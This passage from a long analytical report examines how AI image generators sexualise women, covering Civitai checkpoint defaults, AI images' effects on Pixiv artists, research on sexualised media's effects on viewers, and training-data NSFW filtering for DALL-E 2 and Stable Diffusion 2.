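The concern is stronger where the tagger is wrong or labels sexual detail in ordinary pictures. An auto-tagger that puts "breasts" on photographs of clothed women can train the model to emphasise that feature. Wagner and Cetinic didn't compare the tags with the pictures, so it is unknown how often this happens. They also mention a protective use of the same vocabulary. Haidra, a network of volunteers' computers that generates images, uses a Danbooru-trained tagger to recognise and block abusive images.

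### Ten checkpoints and two words

To show what popular models draw by default, Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded checkpoints on Civitai two one-word prompts, "woman" and "man". All the models started from the same random noise and ran for 15 steps at a guidance scale of 6.5. The researchers compared the results with those from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, the general models from which most of the ten descend.

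The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The two general models showed a smaller difference between the sexes. The prompts contained no sexual words, so the nudity came from the models. This supports the suspicion that some of Civitai's sexual pictures with harmless prompts are more sexual than their makers asked for.

The test can't show how often this happens, because it produced only one picture per model and word. A checkpoint that draws a nude from half of all random seeds would have an even chance of looking harmless. Wagner and Cetinic present the results as an illustration and give no count. Few people type only "woman", and a fuller prompt such as "a woman repairing a bicycle" might produce a clothed woman almost every time.

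It isn't a clean test of Danbooru's influence either. Some of the ten checkpoints draw in a realistic or semi-realistic style, and they also produced nude women, so anime training can't be the whole explanation. Tag-based anime models were trained mostly on the tags "1girl" and "1boy", and the word "woman" appeared less often in their training. A fairer test for such models would run each checkpoint from at least 100 random starts, with "1girl" and "1boy" in everyday scenes, then repeat every run with the tag "general" added. If the tag removed most of the nudity, that would be the first measured evidence that curation by description works in the models people use.

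## Pixiv: what happened when an illustration site admitted AI images

Pictures from NovelAI and other anime generators soon reached Pixiv, the Japanese illustration site from which Danbooru's users had copied many drawings. Pixiv opened in 2007 and had more than 100 million works by 2023, most of them inspired by anime and manga (Japanese comics). It excluded most photography and already allowed adult work. In April 2022, months before the anime generators appeared, the most common tag on the site was "R-18", the label for adult pictures.

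Pixiv existed before AI images, so it allows a before-and-after comparison that Civitai, which has always had them, does not. Pixiv already had its drawing style, its tolerance of sexual pictures and its large audience when AI images arrived.

### Half as many works again

Pixiv had never banned AI images. In *pixiv's policy on AI-generated work*, the company responded to a surge of enquiries about them. From late October 2022, uploaders had to label AI works, the site ranked them separately, and visitors could filter them out of searches, though the filter was off by default.

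*Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (Wei and Tyson, 2024) covers 15.2 million works that 937,130 people posted to Pixiv from January 2022 to early January 2024. Almost 2.5 million of these works, or 16%, had the AI label. Wei and Tyson worked from tags, labels and counts, not from the pictures themselves.

| Measure | Before AI images | After |
|---|---|---|
| New works in a peak week | about 130,000 | about 200,000 (May 2023) |
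| Adult share of new works | about 20% | over 30% |
| Works with a tag for female characters | 41% | 53% |
| Concentration of tags (Gini index) | 0.85 | 0.90 (April 2023), 0.88 (December 2023) |
| New creators of only human-made work, January to April | 69,326 (2022) | 66,463 (2023) |

Total comments stayed about the same while the number of works rose by half, so the average work received roughly a third fewer comments. Wei and Tyson say that views did not keep pace either, but they publish only the AI works' share of views, so total views may have risen or fallen. AI works received about 20% of views in 2023, some eight percentage points below their share of uploads.

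AI works did better on bookmarks, which visitors use to save pictures to their own collection. In April 2023 they received 32% of bookmarks, and nearly twice as many per view as human-made works. The filter may explain part of this, because visitors who dislike AI images can hide them.

### Where the extra adult pictures came from

The adult share could have risen because AI works were more often adult, or because human artists drew more adult pictures to compete. Wei and Tyson take the first explanation as confirmed because AI images made up over half of all adult works by December 2023. That figure doesn't quite confirm it without the AI-generated share of all works that month, which they don't give.

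But any plausible figure leads to the same conclusion. Suppose 30 of every 100 new works were adult and AI produced half of those.

| AI share of all new works | Adult share of AI works | Adult share of human-made works |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 68% | 19% |
| 26% | 58% | 20% |
| 30% | 50% | 21% |

In every row, human artists' works are about as likely to be adult as they were before AI, so the increase came from the added AI images. A visitor who turned on the filter would have seen roughly the old mix if uploaders labelled their works honestly.

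The same method works for female characters. In April 2023, AI works with a female tag made up 25% of all new works, and human-made works with a female tag made up 28%. If about 30% of uploads that month were AI works, 83% of AI works had a female tag, compared with 40% of human-made works. The human figure is again close to the old level. AI uploaders may also have used more tags per picture, which would raise their figure even if they didn't depict female characters more often.

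Training data alone can't account for the adult share of AI works. On Danbooru, the two most explicit ratings cover 22.5% of images. If Danbooru-trained models had reproduced that mix, the adult share of AI works would have been far below the 50% to 68% in the table. The rating systems differ and some of the AI works came from other models, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that what people requested and chose to post mattered a great deal.

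The uploaders' profiles fit this pattern. Among those who stated their gender, about 80% of AI creators were men, compared with half of human artists. Until May 2023, 16.4% of AI works linked to FANBOX, Pixiv's paid subscription service, compared with 5% of human-made works. Free adult pictures may have served as advertisements for paid ones.

### Fewer themes, or more of one?

Wei and Tyson measured the variety of themes with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Here it measures how unequally works are spread across tags:

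G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄)

In this formula, xᵢ is the number of works with tag i, n is the number of tags and x̄ is the average number of works per tag. A higher value means that a few tags dominate. If four tags appear on 10 works each, every difference is zero, so the index is zero. If they appear on 37, 1, 1 and 1 works, the index is 0.675.

The index for Pixiv rose from 0.85 in October 2022 to 0.90 in April 2023. Without adult works, it rose less, from about 0.83 to 0.86. Without works with female tags, it stayed at about 0.79. AI uploaders had repeatedly used the same popular tags for female characters, which widened the gap between common and rare tags.

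Wei and Tyson conclude that adult content and female characters explain the loss of variety. Their test does not isolate these causes, because leaving out works with female tags also removes most of the AI images. On the April 2023 figures, this removes about 25 of every 30 AI works, and AI works make up only about a tenth of what remains. The index would therefore have stayed fairly steady even if AI images had reduced variety for some other reason.

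Other themes can persist even when the index rises. Works with tags for male characters, for example, kept a stable share of a growing total, so their number probably rose. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) found a similar split in work made with text-to-image tools. The most novel pictures became more novel in subject matter over time, while the average picture became less novel.

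### Other trends, missing labels and the events of May 2023

Weekly uploads were stable before October 2022 and then climbed for months, which makes a coincidence unlikely. But some changes in taste had begun earlier. A tag for romance between male characters fell from 35th place in April 2022 to 42nd by July 2022 and 76th by April 2023.

The fall in new human creators is weaker evidence. Wei and Tyson put it at 4.3%, although their counts give 4.1%. The figure compares four months of one year with the same months of the next, and ordinary variation could produce a change of that size. The category also excludes anyone who posted both kinds of work, so a beginner who drew 20 pictures and generated one would not count as a human creator.

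Missing labels are another problem, since uploaders have reasons to hide their use of AI. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) cites research that found undisclosed AI works on DeviantArt, a large American art site that also requires labels. On Pixiv, unlabelled AI works count as human-made, so AI's true share of adult works may be higher than reported. The rise in the overall adult share doesn't depend on the AI labels.

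Four Japanese services then banned or restricted AI work within two days, according to *DLsite, Ci-en, pixiv FANBOX, Fantia Ban AI-Generated Content* (Pineda, 2023). This closed several ways of earning money from it. Around the same time, Pixiv promised to make its filter easier to find, because many users did not know about it, according to *pixiv to tackle the issue of AI art misuse, imitation, data collection* (Automaton, 2023).

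Pixiv's new rules took effect on 31 May. According to the company's announcement (2023), they prohibited users from flooding the site with works or repeatedly copying one artist's style to cause harm. They also allowed Pixiv to label works as AI-generated when uploaders had not.

Weekly uploads fell by about 10%, and human-made works declined along with AI images. Wei and Tyson attribute the decline in human-made works to artists leaving in protest, but their only source for the protest is a Reddit thread. The effects of the protest, the new rules and the loss of income can't be separated. The number of new creators later recovered, perhaps because the stricter rules reassured people who draw by hand.

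### Illustrators compared with comic artists

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) provides a stronger test of the effect on artists. It avoids the confusion of May 2023 by ending its analysis in March, and it uses comics as a comparison group. A comic needs the same face and clothes from panel to panel, which the generators of the time handled badly. In November 2022, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with only 4% of new comics.

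Anything that affected the whole site, such as a holiday, should have affected illustrators and comic artists alike. Kim and colleagues therefore subtracted one group's change from the other's:

effect = change among illustrators − change among comic artists

The comparison used percentage changes and allowed for each artist's usual output and the changing popularity of each franchise, such as Pokémon. The two groups' uploads had followed similar paths before NovelAI launched its generator on 3 October 2022. Afterwards, illustrators posted 10.1% fewer works than the comparison predicted. The shortfall was 14.3% for those whose posts usually linked to sites where they earned money, and about 15% for the most productive 1%. The least productive half posted 7% more.

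Bookmarks fell further, by 28.5% to 32.4% per illustration per month, depending on the calculation. This may overstate the loss, because some visitors may have switched from illustrations to comics, the comparison group, which would lower bookmarks for illustrations and raise them for comics. Bookmarks for the two groups had also begun to diverge two months before the launch, which Kim and colleagues attribute to an unusually large comics fair.

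Differences between franchises strengthen the case for competition. For each franchise, Kim and colleagues divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. Where this ratio was 0.5, bookmarks per illustration fell about 45% further than in a franchise with no AI images (calculated from their fitted line). Uploads differed by about 7%, which could be due to chance.

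Wei and Tyson found that long-standing creators remained as active as before, which seems to contradict these results. But they counted active accounts and total works without a comparison group, and a count of active accounts doesn't show when an illustrator posts nine pictures instead of ten.

The two papers' figures for how much AI users post also appear to conflict. Wei and Tyson found that the median AI creator had posted five works in total, compared with four for the median human artist. Kim and colleagues found that new AI illustrators posted an average of 15.3 works a month, compared with 3.1 for other new illustrators. A few people who post a lot can raise an average without changing the median, and nearly a fifth of the AI illustrators' monthly totals were above 20.

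### What the artists and the site lost

Human illustrators on Pixiv lost attention, and those with the most at stake commercially cut back more than others. They probably lost income too, but Kim and colleagues could not see anyone's earnings. The illustrators most exposed to AI less often used the tags that AI images had filled, and they drew characters from more franchises. This may have helped preserve variety among human-made works.

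Neither study shows that the sexual content caused the harm. AI pictures of clothed characters also compete for bookmarks, and Kim and colleagues did not test adult works separately. If sexual images were especially harmful to artists, illustrators facing mostly adult AI works should have cut back more than those facing an equal number of non-sexual ones. Researchers could use Pixiv's tags to check this.

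The evidence doesn't show that Pixiv lost visitors or that established artists left in large numbers. AI images also didn't replace the most popular human work. To reach the top 1% of its kind, a human-made picture needed three times as many views as an AI image did. Beginners may have been at greater risk, since the typical AI work received more views than the typical human-made one.

A site's attitude to AI can also affect artists. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* found that creators on two Chinese art sites became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. Suspicion also burdens artists. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes how artists who sell commissions draw in front of an audience to settle accusations that they used AI.

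### Pixiv and DeviantArt since 2023

In April 2024 Pixiv banned all pictures that look like photographs, sexual or not. Amber V, in *Pixiv bans all images indistinguishable from photographs, likely to tackle malicious deepfakes*, reports that one user lost access to an account over an AI parody of a *Harry Potter* character as a samurai. The rule bars realistic AI images but not anime-style ones. Pixiv had over 119 million registered users in 2025, but nobody seems to have published a count of its AI images that goes beyond January 2024.

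DeviantArt embraced AI more openly and released its own generator, DreamUp, in late 2022. The site requires clear labels on AI images and lets visitors limit how many they see. According to DeviantArt's *Create AI-Generated Art Fairly with DreamUp*, users may not make explicit images with the tool. They can still upload images from other generators.

Many artists protested, and some left. Tubefilter's *deviantART says artists made $23 million on its platform last year* (2026) quotes DeviantArt's chief executive, Moti Levy, saying the company was "100% right". Levy points to nearly 110 million registered users, three times as many as at the time of an earlier takeover. Creators' sales in 2025 were 12 times those of 2022. These figures don't show how many of the early artists are still active, or how much of the money went to people selling AI images.

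USA Art News' *DeviantArt Is Helping Artists Cut Through The Noise and Fuel Careers* reports more than 100 million new works on DeviantArt in 2025, about ten times Pixiv's pace at its peak in 2023. AI tools may explain much of the volume, but the company doesn't say what share of the works is AI-generated or what share is adult.

### From the gallery back into training data

AI images on Pixiv can become training data for later models when someone copies them to Danbooru and a developer trains a model on Danbooru's collection. Danbooru's users choose images one at a time, so its collection may contain a different share of AI images than Pixiv's. The number of AI images copied to Danbooru is unknown.

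A developer who collected new works directly from Pixiv would get the changed mix. If 60% of AI works were adult, compared with 20% of human-made ones, the adult share of the collection would be 32% when AI works made up 30% of it, and 40% when they made up half. Leaving out everything with the AI label would bring the adult share back to about 20% without an NSFW classifier. But this works only if the label is accurate and stays with the picture when someone copies it.

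As with tag dropout, the captions partly determine whether a larger share of adult images in the training data leads to more sexual results from plain prompts. Pixiv allows only ten tags per work, far fewer than the average Danbooru picture has, so the tags on pictures taken straight from Pixiv may leave more of their content undescribed.

Researchers have also studied training each new model on the output of the previous one. Rare kinds of example tend to disappear first, and quality declines later. This process is called model collapse. In experiments, keeping the original human-made data alongside the generated data largely prevents it. Anime collections are closer to this safer case because they still contain millions of older drawings.

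Generated pictures may even help correct an imbalance. The developers of Illustrious added some, hoping to improve its drawings of men. Collecting whatever people post on Pixiv would instead mostly add more pictures of women. No published experiment has followed sexualised anime images through this loop to see whether later models produce more of them without being asked.

Art sites have tried to keep their pictures out of training sets. DeviantArt's *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets* (2022) introduced a "noai" marker in the code of the site's pages, switched on by default. In 2026 ArtStation, a portfolio site for professional artists, applied a similar marker to all works, including old ones, as 80 Level's *artstation will block ai crawlers from scraping artists work* reports. ArtStation still allows AI art. Developers can ignore the markers, which cover human drawings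 and AI images alike and so don't help a developer collect one without the other.

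## What studies of viewers show about sexualised characters

Sexual content can harm the people it depicts or the people who see it. If a drawn character doesn't resemble a real person, any harm would be to viewers. They may come across pictures they didn't want to see, or think worse of their own bodies or of women. Children may be more vulnerable than adults. Researchers have studied these effects for decades in magazines, television and games, but seldom in anime and hardly at all in AI images.

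### Three large reviews

*Gender and Media Representations* outlines objectification theory, which holds that people who live among sexual images of women learn to see themselves mainly as bodies for others to look at. This self-objectification can lead to body shame and eating disorders.

In *Sexualizing Media Use and Self-Objectification*, Karsay, Knoll and Matthes (2017) combined the results of 50 studies, which had 15,100 participants in total. About half were surveys of people's media habits. The rest were experiments that compared a group shown sexualised pictures, videos or games with a group shown neutral ones. Many experimenters then measured self-objectification by asking people to complete up to 20 sentences beginning "I am" and counting the answers about appearance. The average correlation between exposure and self-objectification was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no link and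 1 means a perfect one.

Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, and his colleagues were far more sceptical in *Does sexualization in video games cause harm in players?* (2022). Across ten studies with 2,010 participants, sexualised games had a correlation of 0.082 with problems such as body dissatisfaction. Across 15 studies with 15,938 participants, the correlation with sexism was 0.040. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

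*Effects of violent and nonviolent sexualized media* (Burnay, Kepes and Bushman, 2021) covers a wider range of material, from scantily dressed characters to hard-core pornography. Across 166 studies with 124,236 participants, exposure to sexualised media had an average correlation of 0.16 with aggressive behaviour, thoughts, feelings and attitudes.

To picture such numbers, divide people at the midpoint into heavier and lighter users. If exposure and outcome both follow a bell curve, the share of heavier users who score above the midpoint on the outcome is

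share = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

With no link at all, the share would be 50%.

| Review | Outcome | Correlation (r) | Heavier users above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karsay and colleagues | Self-objectification | 0.19 | 56% |
| Ferguson and colleagues | Poorer well-being or body image (games) | 0.082 | 53% |
| Ferguson and colleagues | Sexism (games) | 0.040 | 51% |
| Burnay and colleagues | Sexism | 0.08 | 53% |
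| Burnay and colleagues | Seeing women as objects | 0.29 | 59% |

These links are too weak to predict much about any one viewer. But a weak effect can still matter if it is causal and reaches many people. For example, if 5% of a population hold strongly sexist views and exposure raises everyone's sexism score by 0.08 of a standard deviation (equivalent to a correlation of 0.04), the share rises to 5.9%. That is almost 9,000 more people in every million.

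### Why the reviewers disagree

The estimates conflict less than the conclusions do. The well-being result in Ferguson's review missed statistical significance but could still reflect a real effect. Its p-value of 0.066 implies a plausible range from just below zero to about 0.17, which overlaps with the range of 0.15 to 0.23 that Karsay and colleagues give for self-objectification.

The two reviews also measure different things. A woman may often think about her appearance without disliking it. *Self‐Objectification and Disordered Eating* (2018) found a correlation of 0.39 between self-objectification and eating problems across 53 surveys. If sexualised media affected eating only through self-objectification, the expected correlation between media and eating problems would be 0.19 × 0.39, or about 0.07. This is close to what Ferguson's team found for a broader set of problems, so both reviews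 could be right.

Cause and effect are harder to settle. In the surveys, people who care most about their looks may choose media that dwell on looks. Karsay and colleagues found that general use of television or the internet predicted self-objectification about as well as use of sexualised media did. They suggest that general use includes plenty of sexualised content because such content is so common. But we would also expect this result if the sexual content made no difference.

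Experiments avoid this problem, and their average effect was almost the same as the surveys'. But they mostly measure what people think minutes after seeing a few pictures, and only three of the samples in the review followed people over time. A later study, *Predicting Adolescents' Self-Objectification from Sexualized Video Game and Instagram Use* (2020), followed 660 German teenagers. Those who used more sexualised games and Instagram images monitored their bodies more six months later, but only because they had come to value appearance over competence.

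Publication bias is another worry, because journals may reject studies that find no effect. Karsay and colleagues calculate that it would take 7,816 unpublished studies with no effect to make their average non-significant. However, only 50 such studies of typical size would halve the average.

The same review found stronger effects for games than for television. Its evidence on games comes from just four experiments, with 75 to 87 participants each and correlations of about 0.3. In a study of 85 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.21 to be statistically significant. If journals are more likely to publish significant results, small published studies will tend to overestimate the effect.

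Small samples weaken the sceptics' evidence too. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment by Ferguson and colleagues in which playing as a sexualised character did not increase women's body dissatisfaction. The team registered its methods in advance, which makes it harder for researchers' expectations to influence the result. But only 98 women took part, and if they were split into two equal groups, the experiment would have had at most an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.19.

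The sceptics' best argument is that the better-designed studies in Ferguson's review tended to find smaller effects. So did studies of sexism that showed fewer signs of influence from the researchers' expectations. Burnay and colleagues found that sexualised media without added violence had similar effects in published (0.15) and unpublished (0.12) studies. Their overall average also held up in tests for bias, though many of the averages for smaller groups of studies did not.

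### Attitudes to women

The highest figure in the table, 0.29, comes mainly from questionnaires, which may include questions such as whether it is all right for boys to be interested only in pretty women. People who already think so may seek out sexualised media, which could explain some of the correlation. Across all outcomes, Burnay and colleagues found an average of 0.17 in one-off surveys, 0.14 in experiments and 0.11 in studies that followed people over time. Reverse causation therefore probably explains some of the link, but not all of it.

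Violence seems to matter more than sex. Compared with neutral material, sexualised media with violence had an average correlation of 0.25, while sexualised media alone had one of 0.15. When researchers compared violent sexualised media with media that were only violent, the difference was 0.07, which could be due to chance. The amount of clothing made no clear difference. If these results apply to generated images, a platform that wants to protect attitudes to women has more reason to restrict sexual violence than nudity.

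### Studies of anime and hentai

Burnay and colleagues included "anime", "comic" and "cartoon" in their search terms, but they give no separate result for drawings. Research on pornography provides some indirect evidence. *Online Pornography Consumption, Risky Behaviors, and Sexist Attitudes in Adolescence* describes mixed findings, including an experiment that linked pornography to sexism only in certain men, among them those who considered it realistic. If the same applies to anime, its effect should be weaker because viewers know the characters aren't real women, although drawings can also show bodies and acts that photographs can't.

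The main study of people who watch hentai is *The Mediating Role of Rape Myths* (Almeida, Gomes and Carvalho, 2024), which surveyed 906 heterosexual students in Portugal, all of whom had used hentai. The paper's text gives 533 men and 373 women, but one of its tables reverses these numbers.

| Correlation with reported sexual aggression | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| How often they used hentai | 0.13 | 0.15 |
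| Length of a hentai session | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| How often they used pornography with real people | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Belief in rape myths | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Students who used hentai more often were slightly more likely to accept rape myths, which are false beliefs that excuse rape or blame its victims. Almeida and colleagues conclude that these beliefs account for the link between hentai and aggression, and that hentai seems to play a greater role than other pornography. They point out that their models for hentai explain 25% of the variation in aggression for men and 37% for women, compared with 1.2% for women who used pornography with real people.

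That comparison is misleading. How often students used hentai explains only about 2% of the variation by itself, and belief in rape myths accounts for almost all the rest of the 25% and 37%. The 1.2% appears to leave out belief in rape myths, because it is the square of the 0.109 correlation for frequency of use.

Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that the survey can't show that hentai causes aggression. Respondents reported their hentai use over the past year but their aggression over a lifetime, so some of the aggression may have come first. More than half of the 3,663 people who started the survey didn't finish it, and hentai users may differ from other people in ways the survey didn't measure.

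*The differentiation between consumers of hentai pornography and human pornography* (2022) compared people who used both hentai and other pornography with people who used only other pornography and people who used neither, 208 in all. The hentai users were no less attracted to real people and no less interested in a relationship with one. Jonathan Park, one of its authors, told PsyPost that the lack of research had led to "unreasonably severe consequences", such as bans on hentai and some anime.

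Neither study covered body image or the milder sexualised pictures that fill general galleries. The published research therefore doesn't show how strongly an anime swordswoman in figure-hugging armour affects viewers compared with a photograph.

### How people respond to AI images

Prine (2025) notes in *What Reddit Users Reveal About AI Generated Pornography* that research on AI-generated pornography has only just begun. Much of the concern is for the people depicted, and the harm to them doesn't depend on how the pictures affect other viewers. Steel (2026) surveyed 557 American teenagers for *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, and 36% said someone had made a sexualised AI image of them without their consent.

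Studies of viewers have so far measured appeal. In *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women* (Zakreski, Marečková and colleagues, 2026), 649 Czech adults attracted to women, nearly all of them men, rated six kinds of nude picture. They rated AI images as more attractive and more pleasant than real photographs. They rated hentai lower than both, although younger participants liked it more than older ones did. The study used only five pictures of each kind, so a different selection might have changed the ranking.

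Viewers seem to find a picture less arousing when they think it is artificial. *Real is the new sexy* (2024) found this in self-reported arousal, according to PsyPost, using 60 pictures of models in underwear and groups of 57 and 108 people. An AI image can therefore be more attractive than a photograph and still lose some of its appeal once the viewer knows it is artificial.

None of these studies measured body image or attitudes before and after people viewed AI images, and none included people who make them. Someone who spends an evening refining a character's body may respond differently from someone who scrolls past the finished image. Karsay and colleagues suggest that interactivity explains the stronger effects they found for games, but Burnay and colleagues found no larger effect for games (0.12) than for film (0.19) for the outcomes they measured.

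### Unwanted exposure and children

An office worker who asks for a picture of a doctor and gets a nude has a fair complaint, even if seeing the image has no lasting effect. Unwanted exposure should therefore be measured by how often it happens. Even a low rate produces many unwanted images on a large service. ChatGPT's new generator made 700 million images in its first week or so. If one in every thousand had been sexual and unrequested, users would have received 700,000 of them.

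*Young People's Perspectives on Age Verification for Online Pornography in Australia* surveyed 794 people aged 15 to 29 and found that 77% had come across pornography by accident. The median age was 11 for first coming across it by accident and 13 for looking at it on purpose. The survey doesn't separate drawings or AI images from other pornography, and people with strong views on the subject may have been more likely to answer.

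Researchers have less evidence on how such exposure affects children. Karsay and colleagues found no difference by age, but their participants were almost 20 on average, and nearly all were teenagers or young adults. Of the two experiments they describe on sexualised images and girls, one found no effect and the other found girls more susceptible than women. Researchers can't ethically show pornography to children, so they must rely on surveys. Uncertainty about the size of the effect doesn't justify showing sexual images to children who didn't ask for them.

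### Do drawings have victims?

Defenders of sexual drawings argue that an invented adult has no privacy or reputation to harm. No performer can be coerced or underpaid, and an adult who enjoys the picture in private affects nobody else. If drawings replace some pornography made with real people, they may also prevent harm. Szczuka and Szymczyk (2024), in *Computer-generated rough sex*, found that heterosexual participants preferred computer-generated scenes to human ones when the sex was rough. Some may have wanted to be sure nobody was getting hurt, but a stated preference doesn't show that people watch less pornography made with real performers.

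This is a strong argument against banning such pictures for adults, and the weak effects in the reviews support it. Ferguson told PsyPost that fiction "rarely causes social problems", but added that better representation of women in games can still be worth pursuing. But the argument applies only to invented characters. An anime-style nude of a real classmate has a victim, and drawings of children raise separate moral and legal questions.

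A paper summarised by Culture Reframed, a group that campaigns against pornography, argues that drawings without a victim can still shape what viewers consider normal. It bases this on the violence in hentai, nearly all of which targets female characters. That violence is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show how viewers respond. The group also highlights *Crossing the Line*, a study that linked "niche" pornography to the use of child abuse material. The link can't be attributed to hentai specifically, because the "niche" category also included sexualised non-human characters and gay male content, and the sample was mostly heterosexual males.

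Another reply is that a woman who opens a shared gallery of fantasy art and finds mostly sexualised women may leave, even if the pictures don't change how she sees her body. Both she and the site lose out if she no longer shows her work there. This objection doesn't depend on psychological harm, and it supports filters and separate sections more than bans. But none of these studies measures how many people leave for this reason.

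Two experiments would answer most of these questions. In the first, adults would see the same adult characters either drawn or photographed, and either sexualised or not, without knowing what the study was about. Researchers would measure body image and attitudes to women straight away and some weeks later. They would need about 1,200 people for a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.08, and nearly 5,000 to tell whether the effects of drawings and photographs differ by that much.

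In the second experiment, an art site would hide sexualised images by default for a random half of its new adult members and compare how many in each half were still visiting and posting six months later.

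## Removing sexual images before training: DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.0

A developer who wants a model to draw fewer sexual pictures can delete such pictures from the dataset before training. OpenAI did this for DALL-E 2, released in April 2022, and Stability AI did it for Stable Diffusion 2.0 that November. Both companies also deleted many harmless pictures, mostly of people, and then had to fix the problems this caused.

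### How OpenAI built its filter

OpenAI had hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, far too many to check by hand. In its 2022 account of the work, OpenAI describes training classifiers to find sexual content and graphic violence. Staff defined each category, gathered a few hundred examples and trained a first version. They then improved it in two ways:

- To reduce false alarms, people labelled pictures that the current version had flagged. The team deliberately set it to flag too much, so most of these pictures were harmless.
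- To find what the classifier missed, the team trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data. They noted which sexual or violent pictures these versions tended to overlook, searched the whole collection for similar ones and had people label those too.

For the final run, OpenAI chose a threshold that would let very few unwanted images through, even if it meant losing good ones. It reasoned that a developer can always teach a model something new later, but has great difficulty making it forget. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break OpenAI's content policy.

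When sexual images are rare, a filter can easily remove more safe pictures than sexual ones. Schuhmann and colleagues report that one of LAION's image classifiers detected 96.45% of NSFW pictures and wrongly discarded 7.96% of safe ones. If 30 of every 1,000 pictures were NSFW, a classifier with those error rates would remove 29 of them along with 77 of the 970 safe pictures, so almost three quarters of the discarded pictures would be safe.

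To check that the filter worked, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. The copy trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit content when prompted for it, but OpenAI gives no rates.

### Weighting women back in

Filtering also worsened gender bias in the model's images. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered data generated more men than women, while the one trained on filtered data generated almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It suggested that the original dataset may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers used for filtering may also have been biased.

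The overall loss looks too small to explain the CEO pictures. If the two words had been equally common at first, the share of "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to 47.8%. The filter may have removed a much larger share of the business-related pictures that showed women, or the sample of generated CEOs may have been small. OpenAI doesn't say how many CEO pictures it looked at.

Its remedy was to make some of the remaining pictures count more in training. The team trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the original and filtered datasets, to guess which of the two an image came from. Each remaining image then received this weight:

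weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

P is the probability that the classifier assigns. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 that a picture came from the unfiltered dataset, the weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so the picture counts four times as much.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, and a filter removes 14% of the pictures of women and 6% of those of men. That leaves 860 women and 940 men. A classifier that could tell only women from men would give each picture of a woman a 0.511 probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, and so a weight of 1.047. Each picture of a man would get a probability of 0.489 and a weight of 0.957. Each group would then count as 900 pictures.

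This works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A perfect one would learn exactly which images the filter rejects and give every remaining image the same weight, so the imbalance would stay. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier, built on a small CLIP model, that recognised broad categories.

After further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where OpenAI had noticed bias. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within 1% of their original values.

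The weights cannot restore the variety of the deleted pictures, though. They may even have increased the influence of mildly sexualised images that passed the filter, because those resemble the deleted ones. OpenAI reports no test of this. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, published the following year, again mentions sexualised images of women and biases that the filter may have learned.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and a threshold of 0.1

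Stability AI filtered its training data with a detector already published by LAION, the group behind LAION-5B. The detector gives each picture a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company trained the new model from scratch on a part of LAION-5B filtered at "punsafe=0.1". This threshold excluded a picture with a score of 0.15, for example, even though the detector rated it 85% likely to be safe.

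Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, explained the decision on Discord: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." A model trained on both can combine them, and a company can't supervise what people do with a model they have downloaded. Stability AI chose to remove the sexual content, though other developers have considered removing images of children instead.

The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that some users accused the company of censorship and of restricting artistic freedom. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for unrestricted models, and one of its moderators argued that nobody limits what an artist can draw with a brush. Mostaque replied that users could add NSFW content themselves through fine-tuning. Like OpenAI, he thought adding something to a model was much easier than removing it.

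Other users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people. Stability AI agreed in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), reporting that the new dataset had greatly improved images of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people".

Stability AI released version 2.1 about two weeks after 2.0. According to the copy of its model card hosted by Microsoft, the company trained the model for another 55,000 steps at the old threshold, then 155,000 at a threshold of 0.98. At the new threshold, it discarded only pictures that the detector scored as almost certainly unsafe.

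Stability AI said the looser filter still removed adult content and produced fewer false alarms. But a threshold of 0.98 keeps a picture that the detector rates 95% likely to be unsafe, so some sexual images probably returned along with the harmless ones. The company didn't say how many of either returned. Ghosh and Caliskan found sexualised pictures of Latin American women in the output of version 2.1, but they didn't test 2.0, so their results can't show whether the looser threshold was responsible.

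### What the text encoder changed

In version 2.0, Stability AI also replaced the text encoder for prompts, OpenAI's CLIP, with OpenCLIP, which LAION had developed. Users soon noticed that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a popular fantasy artist, to a prompt no longer had the desired effect. Celebrities had also become harder to generate. Artnet News' *A Top A.I. Art Generator's Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work* presented the loss of artists' styles as a ban.

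Mostaque denied removing artists' work from the training data. He attributed the drop in NSFW content to the cleaned data, and the other changes to the way the model encodes text (Fortune, 2022). He said OpenAI had trained its encoder on a private collection with many artists and celebrities, while LAION's data had far fewer. If a name is rare in an encoder's training data, the numbers the encoder produces for that name carry little information. The denoiser then can't easily connect the name with a style, even if it was trained on the artist's pictures.

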